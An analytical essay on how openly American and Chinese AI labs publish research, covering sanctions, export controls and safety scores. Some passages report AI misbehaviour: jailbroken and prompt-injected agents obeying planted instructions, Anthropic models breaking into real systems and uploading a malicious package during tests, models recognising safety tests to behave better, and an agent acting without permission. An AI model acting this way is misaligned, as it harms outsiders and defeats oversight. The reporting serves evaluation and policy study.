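OpenAI set the pattern for closed models with its GPT-4 report of March 2023. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted with reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. It disclosed that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller training runs, so competitors learned that such forecasts were possible.

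Google disclosed slightly more in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5. The report identifies the models as mixture-of-experts transformers and names the chips Google used, but does not give the number of weights or experts. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models deal mainly with safety tests and describe the training data only in broad categories.

The table compares the GPT-4 report with DeepSeek's V3 report. It also includes gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025.

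| Item | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | Withheld | 117 billion, 5.1 billion per token | 671 billion, 37 billion per token |
| Attention | Withheld | GQA, with a short window in every other layer | MLA, with equations |
| Amount of training text | Withheld | "Trillions of tokens" | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Chip time | Withheld | 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100s | 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s |
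| Learning rate and batch size | Withheld | Withheld | Full schedule |
| Reinforcement learning | Human feedback, no details | Similar to o3, no algorithm | GRPO, with its formula |
| Training data | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Weights | Withheld | Released | Released |

OpenAI had to disclose the architecture of gpt-oss, because users' software needs it to run the model. It withheld most of what the weights don't reveal, including the exact amount of training text and the reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek chose to publish both. It also published the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and said it held the rate constant until its V3 model had trained on 10 trillion tokens. A developer planning a similar run could start from that schedule instead of paying for its own trials.

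DeepSeek's reports don't include everything needed to reproduce its work, though. They give few details about where the training text came from, and ByteDance's first attempt to reproduce one of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning results fell 17 points short.

Some American developers are about as open as DeepSeek. VentureBeat reports that Arcee trained Trinity Large for $20 million, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips for 33 days. Arcee used 20 trillion tokens, half of them synthetic, and released an early version of the model that had no instruction training. Alibaba, a Chinese company, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest 2025 model. Whether a company sells access to a closed model is therefore a better guide to what it publishes than its nationality is.

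Companies can be late in publishing even the documents they have promised. In April 2025, Google had still not published a model card (a short report on safety and performance) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product.

### The advantage of reading without publishing

A closed laboratory can use everything that open laboratories publish and give nothing in return. Suppose three laboratories each discover one method a year that would save each of the others a month. If all three publish, each saves two months. If one stops publishing, it still saves two months, while the other two save only one each. If all three stop, none of them saves any time. Each laboratory can therefore gain on the others by keeping its discovery secret, but all three are worse off if they all do.

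Secrecy also has disadvantages for the laboratory that chooses it. Researchers in Singapore and at ByteDance found faults in GRPO and published corrections within about two months of R1's release, and DeepSeek could use them. OpenAI could not get the same help with the algorithm behind o1, because nobody outside the company had seen it. Many researchers also want credit for their work, so a company that forbids publication may find it harder to hire them.

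Two laboratories could hardly agree informally to publish as much as they use from each other's research, because if one didn't disclose its methods, the other couldn't check which published ones it had used.

### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In March 2026 NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, announced a short-lived policy of turning away many Chinese companies. The American foundation that runs the conference released its handbook for authors on 23 March. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing institutions under American sanctions.

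The handbook linked to a search tool from the US Treasury's sanctions office, according to The Transmitter (2026). The tool covers several lists with different legal effects. Reuters reported that the rule would exclude Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters reporter Baptista noted that earlier rules had covered fewer institutions.

Within days, the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do academic work for it, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). On 26 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. About 873 Chinese entities were on the Treasury's main blocking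 list, according to Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026).

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) followed this with its *Statement* (2026) on 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, though Chinese academic societies could still evaluate such papers and recognise their influence.

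That same day, four days after releasing the handbook, the conference reversed the rule and apologised. NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering far more restrictions than the law required it to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It still had to follow the legally required restrictions. If those concern the list that Tang counted, several hundred Chinese entities remain excluded, though few of them are likely to do AI research. The current handbook has only one line on institutional eligibility, which refers authors to US State Department guidelines.

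CAST did not reverse its decision when NeurIPS reversed its own. The Wire China reported in April that CAST still refused to count the papers as achievements, and that Chinese science bodies had asked the organisers of domestic conferences how to make those events more competitive. A Chinese scientist who had helped run reviewing at NeurIPS said that many peers had decided not to submit, fearing that a paper there could harm their careers. But the break was far from complete, as the 2026 organising committee includes people from Peking University and the Chinese company Ant Group.

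No count of Chinese submissions to NeurIPS 2026 is available. At IJCAI 2026, an older international AI conference, Chinese researchers submitted more papers than researchers from any other country, even though the computing federation had lowered the conference's rating, according to Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026). Visa problems then kept many of them from attending. Given those submissions, official disapproval may discourage Chinese researchers less than the NeurIPS boycott suggested, though a lower rating is milder than a boycott call.

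The methods that matter most to model developers would still have spread without a conference, since DeepSeek and Moonshot published most of theirs in online reports. But researchers would have lost criticism, conversations and contacts, which are already under strain. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that joint American and Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019. A computer scientist at an American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

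### Whether Chinese openness is shrinking

In spring 2026, VentureBeat reported that Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai were turning towards proprietary products, and that senior engineers had left Qwen. Later releases suggest the shift was partial at most. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and Z.ai and Alibaba then released new open models.

Chinese developers may attach more conditions to their models. Goldman Sachs thinks they could charge cloud platforms for hosting open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). Moonshot's 2025 licence for Kimi K2 already required the largest commercial users to display the model's name in their products.

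Licences on model weights restrict the exchange of methods much less than they restrict use of the weights. Fireworks built a product on Kimi K3, so it is subject to Moonshot's licence terms. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's attention residuals in a model it trained itself, and a stricter licence for K3's weights would not affect that model. Moonshot could limit that kind of use only by publishing less or by patenting its methods.

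The Chinese government has been trying to balance openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which many observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for security and controllability, and argues that Beijing had not yet decided how to combine these with openness. That month, Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

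On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of some, such as AI that generates malicious code, and require a licence for the rest, such as AI that helps find security flaws in software. The ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

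The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers from the controls, according to Xinhua. Companies that want to open-source a restricted technology would automatically receive a licence almost as soon as they file. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, because the ministry distinguishes selling a service from transferring the technology behind it.

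Even if licences are granted automatically, companies must now tell the government about a restricted technology before releasing it, and officials could later make approval harder without a new law. It is also unclear how the rules would treat a first paper on a restricted technique, since the exemption for papers covers work that is already public. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow but has made clear that it can.

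The ministry required companies to register certain transfers immediately, before the rules became final. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster (cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global*, 2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same account as saying that AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Kimi K3.1 Pro and a MiniMax model with the DSpark component appeared that autumn, so the new procedure had no obvious immediate effect on releases.

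### American rules on research with China

American export rules generally exempt published information, including papers and open-source code that anyone can obtain. A Google researcher therefore needs no licence to publish a paper that DeepSeek's engineers will read. The government has more control over money, jobs and partnerships. According to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre, the Defense Department told 30 universities in August 2026 to audit their work with institutions on its "1286 list" of foreign bodies that it considers a risk to research security.

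Such measures can discourage legal work. Ren Mengye of New York University, quoted in The Wire China, says researchers worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Some of this caution dates from the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage from Donald Trump's first term that ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage.

Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would go much further. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced it in January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1. The bill would ban importing Chinese AI technology and exporting American AI technology to China, and would bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with many Chinese institutions. Read broadly, the import ban could apply to a startup that downloads Qwen's weights.

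The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and it does not appear to have become law. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, though Hawley or another member could reintroduce it. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that people in Silicon Valley were still arguing over whether to ban Chinese open models when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. In November, Nous Research openly released a model built on Alibaba's weights.

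In June 2026 the Trump administration also ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new Claude models, citing national security. Some of Anthropic's own employees were foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone, according to Sherwood News. The Shenzhen centre's bulletin reported that the Commerce Department had withdrawn the order by early July. The order covered the use of finished models, not published research, but it shows how hard it can be to separate foreign from domestic recipients even within one American company.

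### Did one side publish less because the other did?

The timing suggests that American and Chinese laboratories did not start withholding research in response to each other. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in March 2023, before Liang Wenfeng had founded DeepSeek, and DeepSeek described MLA, V3 and R1 in detail over the next two years.

Rivalry between American companies explains their secrecy better than Chinese competition does. DeepMind's publication rules followed investors' worries that Google had lost its early lead to OpenAI, according to the Financial Times account quoted by Slashdot. Chinese competition can't have been the original reason to keep methods secret, though it may since have become another.

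Liang explained DeepSeek's openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves. He argued that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead in a fast-moving field, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek lost little by publishing and gained respect that helped it attract talented people. He also said that China should start contributing to innovation after decades of benefiting from other countries' work. This last reason is a kind of reciprocity, but for past Western research, so it does not depend on what OpenAI publishes now.

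Openness can also help a company with few foreign customers compete abroad. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals* (2026) cites an AI investor who expects open Chinese models to take market share, and possibly future revenue, from closed American ones. If Chinese companies release open models for this reason, they might close them as they gain paying customers, whatever American companies do. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen3-Max closed fits that prediction, but Moonshot's open release of the much larger Kimi K3 does not.

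Some evidence suggests that one side's openness encouraged the other's. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history on open source. About six months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. DeepSeek's success probably influenced the decision, but OpenAI still kept its reinforcement learning algorithm secret.

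Governments and scientific bodies have been quicker to retaliate than companies. CAST withdrew its support from NeurIPS four days after the sanctions rule appeared, and kept to that decision after the conference dropped the rule. It is less clear whether the October export draft was retaliation. It came a month after Washington accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, but Yang (2026), in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs*, had already reported in July that Beijing was considering such controls. The commerce ministry described the draft as a routine revision aimed at no particular country.

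## The case for counting help to foreign competitors as worse

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have both argued in essays that it matters a great deal which country leads in AI. Neither essay is mainly about published papers, but a researcher who wants to justify counting help to foreign competitors as worse would probably start from reasons like theirs. The case involves four separate arguments, each of which needs its own premises.

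| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Care | The foreign developer takes fewer precautions than a domestic one, and the published method makes its models capable enough for that to matter |
| Lead | The leading developers would use extra time for safety work, and the publication helps the follower more than it helps them |
| State | The foreign government can get the capability from its developers, would do harm with it, and could do less harm without the publication |
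| Jurisdiction | Domestic law and oversight make domestic developers safer, and foreign law does less for foreign ones |

A researcher can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest. Only the care argument is about how developers behave, so it is the easiest to test.

### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

The broadest comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and graded only the areas they knew well. The table shows the overall scores and four of the six areas.

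| Company | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | D | C- |
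| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | D | C- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D- | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | D- | F |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points. The best and worst American companies are 2.01 points apart, nearly twice the gap between the two countries' averages. The Chinese companies are all within 0.41 points of one another.

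Nationality still predicts the scores fairly well. Of the 15 pairs of one American and one Chinese company, the American company scores higher in 13. The two exceptions are xAI's pairings with Z.ai and Alibaba, which both score above it. The gap is wider for the top three American companies, which average 2.32. The institute's previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), also found those three well ahead of a group that included Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

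The size of the gap depends heavily on what the experts were grading. In risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the American companies' grades average about 1.8 when converted to points and the Chinese companies' average zero, but reviewers can credit only the tests a company discloses. In current harms, which covers outside safety benchmark results, safeguards, reported incidents and military use, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4. Chinese developers therefore look much worse on documented precautions than on observed results. But the American companies' grades for current harms also reflect lawsuits over suicides and other incidents, so the near tie doesn't show that the models are equally safe.

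The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. Z.ai answered its survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not mark companies down just for lacking the voluntary pledges common in America. Its index does not include Moonshot.

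Chinese developers disclose little about their safety testing. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and without a similar count for American models, the figure doesn't show how far apart the two countries are. DeepSeek's R1 paper does discuss safety, and rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with an early version of GPT-4o.

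Direct tests of the models avoid the problem of disclosure. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

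These large differences are in behaviour rather than paperwork. CAISI has an interest in the result, since its announcement quotes the commerce secretary on the danger of relying on foreign AI, but a gap of 94 to 8 is hard to attribute to bias. The choice of companies is a bigger limitation. OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest scores in the safety index, while DeepSeek has the lowest of the three Chinese companies. A test of xAI against Alibaba might have produced quite different results.

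Moonshot's Kimi K3 also had weak safeguards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI asked it to write software exploits and attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no comparable result for American safeguards, because the testers had switched those off to measure what the models could do. K3 was much less capable than the best American models. On average it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, while they reached step 28.5, and it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. Uplift matters to the care argument because a method that made K3 better at such tasks would also make its weak safeguards more dangerous.

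### Incidents at the highest-scoring companies

In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 opened an account on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real.

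Anthropic later recreated parts of the incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The company's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a similar problem at OpenAI, where several models had reached Hugging Face's systems during testing.

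The two companies with the best safety scores had models that attacked outsiders by mistake. Their written policies and tests did not prevent this, which weakens the assumption that a high score means low risk. Capability probably matters too, since a weaker model might not have managed the attacks. In Anthropic's favour, the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases, published what it found and agreed to an investigation by METR. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese developers have had incidents as serious. The safety index does list one incident at Alibaba, in which an AI agent acted without permission, and reviewers thought the company had handled it properly.

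Good test results may also become less reassuring in both countries, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that a scenario was a test to noticing almost as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

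The evidence supports giving more weight to a month of uplift for DeepSeek than to a month for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. But it doesn't support giving developers extra weight just because they are Chinese, since by the same standard xAI would deserve about as much extra weight as Alibaba.

### Whether a smaller lead means less safety work

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that democratic countries need a healthy lead in AI. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to give whoever has it a decisive military and economic advantage. He argues that in a close race, each side would abandon caution for fear that the other might get there first. Because a lead would give democratic countries a margin for error, he thinks every month of it matters.

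In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had analysed the same problem without dividing the competitors into nations. He worries that developers racing to be first may accept more risk to move faster. Suppose a set of safety tests delays a model by three months. A developer with an eight-month lead can run the tests and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead can't. Openness about source code and scientific results could shorten the lead until the winner has no time for such precautions.

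Eight months and two months are in fact two estimates of DeepSeek's distance from the American frontier in spring 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which fixed its own set of tests in advance and included some that were not public, found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI assumes that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

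*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*δ* − *θ*))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the scale it reports, 200 points multiply the odds of solving any given task by three. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high.

A single paper would usually remove only a small part of an eight-month lead. Amodei writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that leading developers often find improvements equivalent to multiplying their compute by about 1.2, sometimes by 2, and very occasionally by 10. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, a 1.2-fold improvement saves about five weeks. The follower would gain at most that much time, because developers also advance by buying more chips.

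Publishing a method shrinks the lead by the competitor's full gain only if the leader already had the method, since a new one helps both sides. Amodei, for example, expected both American and Chinese laboratories to apply DeepSeek's efficiency improvements soon. The argument about the lead is therefore strongest against publishing an American laboratory's own unpublished methods, and much weaker against publishing an academic's idea that is new to everyone.

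It is also doubtful that American companies would use a longer lead to work on safety. The safety index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Aschenbrenner could cite this as evidence that pressure from trailing competitors makes companies less cautious. But each of these companies also has American competitors, most of them closer than DeepSeek, so slowing DeepSeek by a month would give Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI.

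Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they support having the option to slow or pause development, provided other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stop at the same time under terms everyone can verify. A longer American lead doesn't meet that condition, and it might make Chinese companies less willing to agree, since they would be stopping while behind.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that talk of a struggle for national survival helps create the race it describes, because governments that believe it turn to military force and deterrence, and their rivals respond in kind. Lawfare points out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecast, which gave him a reason to promote the forecast but doesn't make his reasoning wrong.

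### How safety researchers apply these ideas

Bostrom does not recommend general secrecy. He thinks the short-term effects of more openness are mostly good, and that openness about safety measures and developers' goals is probably good in the long term too. He is concerned about openness in source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities. Whether openness is desirable may also depend on whom a researcher wants to benefit. People alive today gain from faster progress, while someone who gives equal weight to all future generations may care more about avoiding a disaster.

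Much safety research is hard to classify under this scheme. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Their methods might expose a model that is deceiving its users, which makes them a safety measure. The methods might also suggest a more efficient design, which makes them the kind of science that could make a race closer. Constitutional AI similarly had two uses when DeepSeek adopted it for V3. A researcher who follows Bostrom has to judge which use is likely to matter more.

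Safety researchers have disagreed for a decade about how open AI research should be. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, describes a community divided over which parts to open, with many people afraid that secrecy would concentrate power in a few hands. The essay *Should AI Be Open*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, traces much of the disagreement to the expected speed of progress. If AI passes human ability slowly, there will be many similar systems and time to adjust them. The main worry is then who controls them, so openness helps. If AI passes human ability suddenly and is hard to control, only developers who have prepared will manage it safely, and openness gives the technology to those who haven't.

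Others think secrecy is a poor strategy even against an enemy. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* discusses a 1989 essay in which Arthur Kantrowitz argued that when countries compete over technology, the long-term harm of secrecy exceeds its benefits, so more open societies end up ahead. If Kantrowitz was right, withholding papers from China could eventually shorten the American lead. But a long-term advantage matters little to someone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects the outcome to be decided within a few years.

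### What a government might do with the capability

The state argument can hold even if a Chinese developer is as careful as an American one. Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek as an adversary and described its staff as smart, curious researchers. But he objected that they are "beholden to an authoritarian government" that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad, and would be less restrained if it matched America in AI.

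He described two possible worlds. If China could get millions of advanced chips, both countries would have extremely powerful AI. China might then put more talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take the overall lead. If China couldn't get the chips, only America and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Anthropic has since published two similar scenarios for 2028. In the worse one, authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and use the best models to automate repression on a large scale.

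Members of Congress have made similar claims about particular companies. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which spread through America because it was cheap and worked, and was then expensive to remove. The foreword says such technology develops under the Communist Party's authority. An annex covers Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the Chinese military's cyber force. Z.ai and Alibaba deny supporting the military.

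Company safety scores don't refute this argument, because a developer may test its models thoroughly and still have to hand them over. Whether it could refuse matters more, and there is some evidence that the two countries differ on this. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse its own military in public.

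American companies' freedom to refuse has limits, though. Anthropic complied with the Trump administration's order to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. That freedom also doesn't prevent harm. According to the safety index, the American military used AI to help choose targets in its campaign against Iran. When an interviewer asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that a human had made the final decision. The state argument therefore has to rest on a judgment that China's government would do more harm with a given capability than America's would, not just on the claim that governments use AI militarily. China's weaker courts, controlled press and lack of competitive elections are reasons to think so, at least for repression at home.

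The last premise is that the government could do less harm without the publication. Amodei's essay supports this better for chips than for papers. American companies can't use a chip that China buys, and without millions of chips China could not train the largest models. A paper is available to both countries at once, and Amodei did not ask researchers to stop publishing. Many forms of surveillance also work with existing models. A new attention method might make those models cheaper to run, but it would seldom give the government a capability it lacked.

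### Developers beyond the reach of domestic law

An American researcher can expect American law to catch some of the mistakes that American developers make, but American legal and public checks work much less well against a company in Hangzhou. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set rules for the largest developers, and the Illinois law requires independent audits. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides. Congress can summon executives, and employees can talk to the press.

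But Chinese law does regulate AI developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Chinese companies must register their algorithms, pass security assessments before offering a service and label generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspension of the service and, in some cases, prison. In some respects these rules are stricter than American ones. As of June 2026, though, China had no binding national rule that specifically covered the extreme risks of the most advanced models, such as loss of control.

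China may be starting to fill that gap. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that the authorities have begun building a state benchmark for testing models, although the concerns he lists, such as data leaks and false answers, are fairly ordinary. Analysts quoted by Shen (2026), in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, expect Beijing to reconsider its rules on open weights as Chinese models approach the frontier.

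Open weights also weaken the jurisdiction argument. Hall says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open models exposes the limits of developer-controlled safeguards. Once anyone can download a model, neither government can make the developer withdraw it. The same is true of the open models from OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. American law can still govern American companies that use a Chinese model, so some oversight remains.

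The jurisdiction argument also applies to Mistral, which is outside American law and has the lowest score in the safety index. Few people who favour a foreign premium seem to have France in mind. They could reply that Mistral must obey the European Union's AI Act, and that American officials can work with French ones. In that case, their concern is the quality of foreign oversight and the prospects for cooperation, and whether a developer is foreign is only a rough sign of those.

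### The view from China

For a researcher at DeepSeek, the foreign competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The care argument gives this researcher little reason to count help to American developers as worse, except perhaps help to xAI. The lead argument does not give the usual reason either, since China has no lead to protect. If a longer American lead makes the world safer, the researcher should welcome it. To accept Aschenbrenner's reasoning, Chinese researchers would have to trust that American companies would use the time well and that the American government would not exploit the advantage.

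Many of them would not share that trust. *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026), a Chinese magazine, published a translation of an American think tank's report on the dangers of Chinese AI, with a preface asking readers to approach it critically. The editors point out that America controls much of the world's computing, payment, satellite and software systems and can use them as weapons, citing the restriction of Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine. They see Chinese AI as a way to break that monopoly, and American safety warnings as a pretext for holding China back.

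The jurisdiction argument applies equally to both countries, because Chinese regulators have no more power over OpenAI than American ones have over DeepSeek. If researchers in both countries count help to foreign competitors as worse for that reason, each group withholds work from the other, though neither has shown that the other's developers are more dangerous. The state argument also has a Chinese version, but the two versions may not be equally sound. Someone with no stake in either country could compare the two governments' records and reach a conclusion, but could not accept that help is worse simply because the recipient is foreign.

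### Which arguments depend on nationality

Applying each argument to non-Chinese developers, from the position of an American safety researcher, helps show what the argument depends on.

| Argument | Applied to xAI, an American company | Applied to Mistral, a French company | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Applies, given its low score | Applies, given its lower score | The developer's own practice |
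| Lead | Applies whenever a more careful company is ahead | Applies if Mistral gets close to the frontier | Who leads, by how much, and how they use the time |
| State | Depends on one's view of the American government | Depends on one's view of the French government | The government's intentions and its power over the developer |
| Jurisdiction | Does not apply | Applies | Where the developer is based, and the law there |

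Only the jurisdiction argument depends on a developer being foreign. The state argument depends on nationality only because it concerns which government a company answers to. It can justify counting help to Chinese companies as worse without justifying the same for French ones, and it could even count against an American company that offered its government unconditional help. According to the safety index, xAI has committed itself to military work "without ideological constraints".

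The care and lead arguments do not depend on nationality. They can still justify counting help to Chinese developers as worse, because those developers currently score lower on safety than most American ones and are behind them. That extra weight should change if those facts change. If Alibaba published a serious safety framework and its models resisted jailbreaks as well as Anthropic's, the care argument would no longer be a reason to weigh help to Alibaba more heavily than help to Anthropic, though the state argument would be as strong as before.

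## Whether the extra weight survives mutual benefit

The arguments for a foreign premium are based on what a foreign developer gains from a paper, and omit what the publisher's own side gains from foreign papers. That omission matters now that the leading Chinese laboratories are more open than the American ones. If American developers gain enough from Chinese papers, publishing may be worthwhile even if it gives China some help.

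### The self-interested case for openness

In August 2025 the American researcher Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. *Towards American Truly Open Models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that the United States gained its lead in AI by publishing its research and is losing it as its best laboratories stop publishing. A closed laboratory can try only so many ideas, and it spends most of its resources on its next model. Outside researchers can work on ideas that may take two, five or ten years to produce results, but they need strong models to experiment on. Lambert wants the country to keep at least one laboratory with more than 10,000 leading chips that builds and releases such models.

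Lambert's main evidence is that researchers increasingly work with Chinese models. By August 2025, versions of Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40 percent of new language models on Hugging Face each month, while the share based on Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50 percent to 15 percent. Much of the research on RL with checkable answers also used Qwen. In *The American DeepSeek Project*, also in Interconnects, Lambert adds that researchers around the world commonly read far more new papers from Chinese organisations than from Western ones.

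Others defend the exchange itself. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that Western and Chinese researchers enrich each other's work, and that it would be a "massive loss" if they stopped trading ideas. Gallo and colleagues accept that governments will restrict some research for security reasons, but want exemptions for "pre-competitive" work, meaning research still far from a product. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) presents computer scientist James Landay's case that science needs fully open models, because the weights are only a small part of what goes into a model.

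Rao says both sides gain, while Lambert says the publisher gains, through attention and other people's improvements, and wants that publisher to be American. Either claim would weaken the case for a premium. But the ATOM figures and the later survey of about 1,500 models in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) both measure the use of open weights. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen gets a cheaper product, but that doesn't show how many months American developers have saved by reading Chinese papers.

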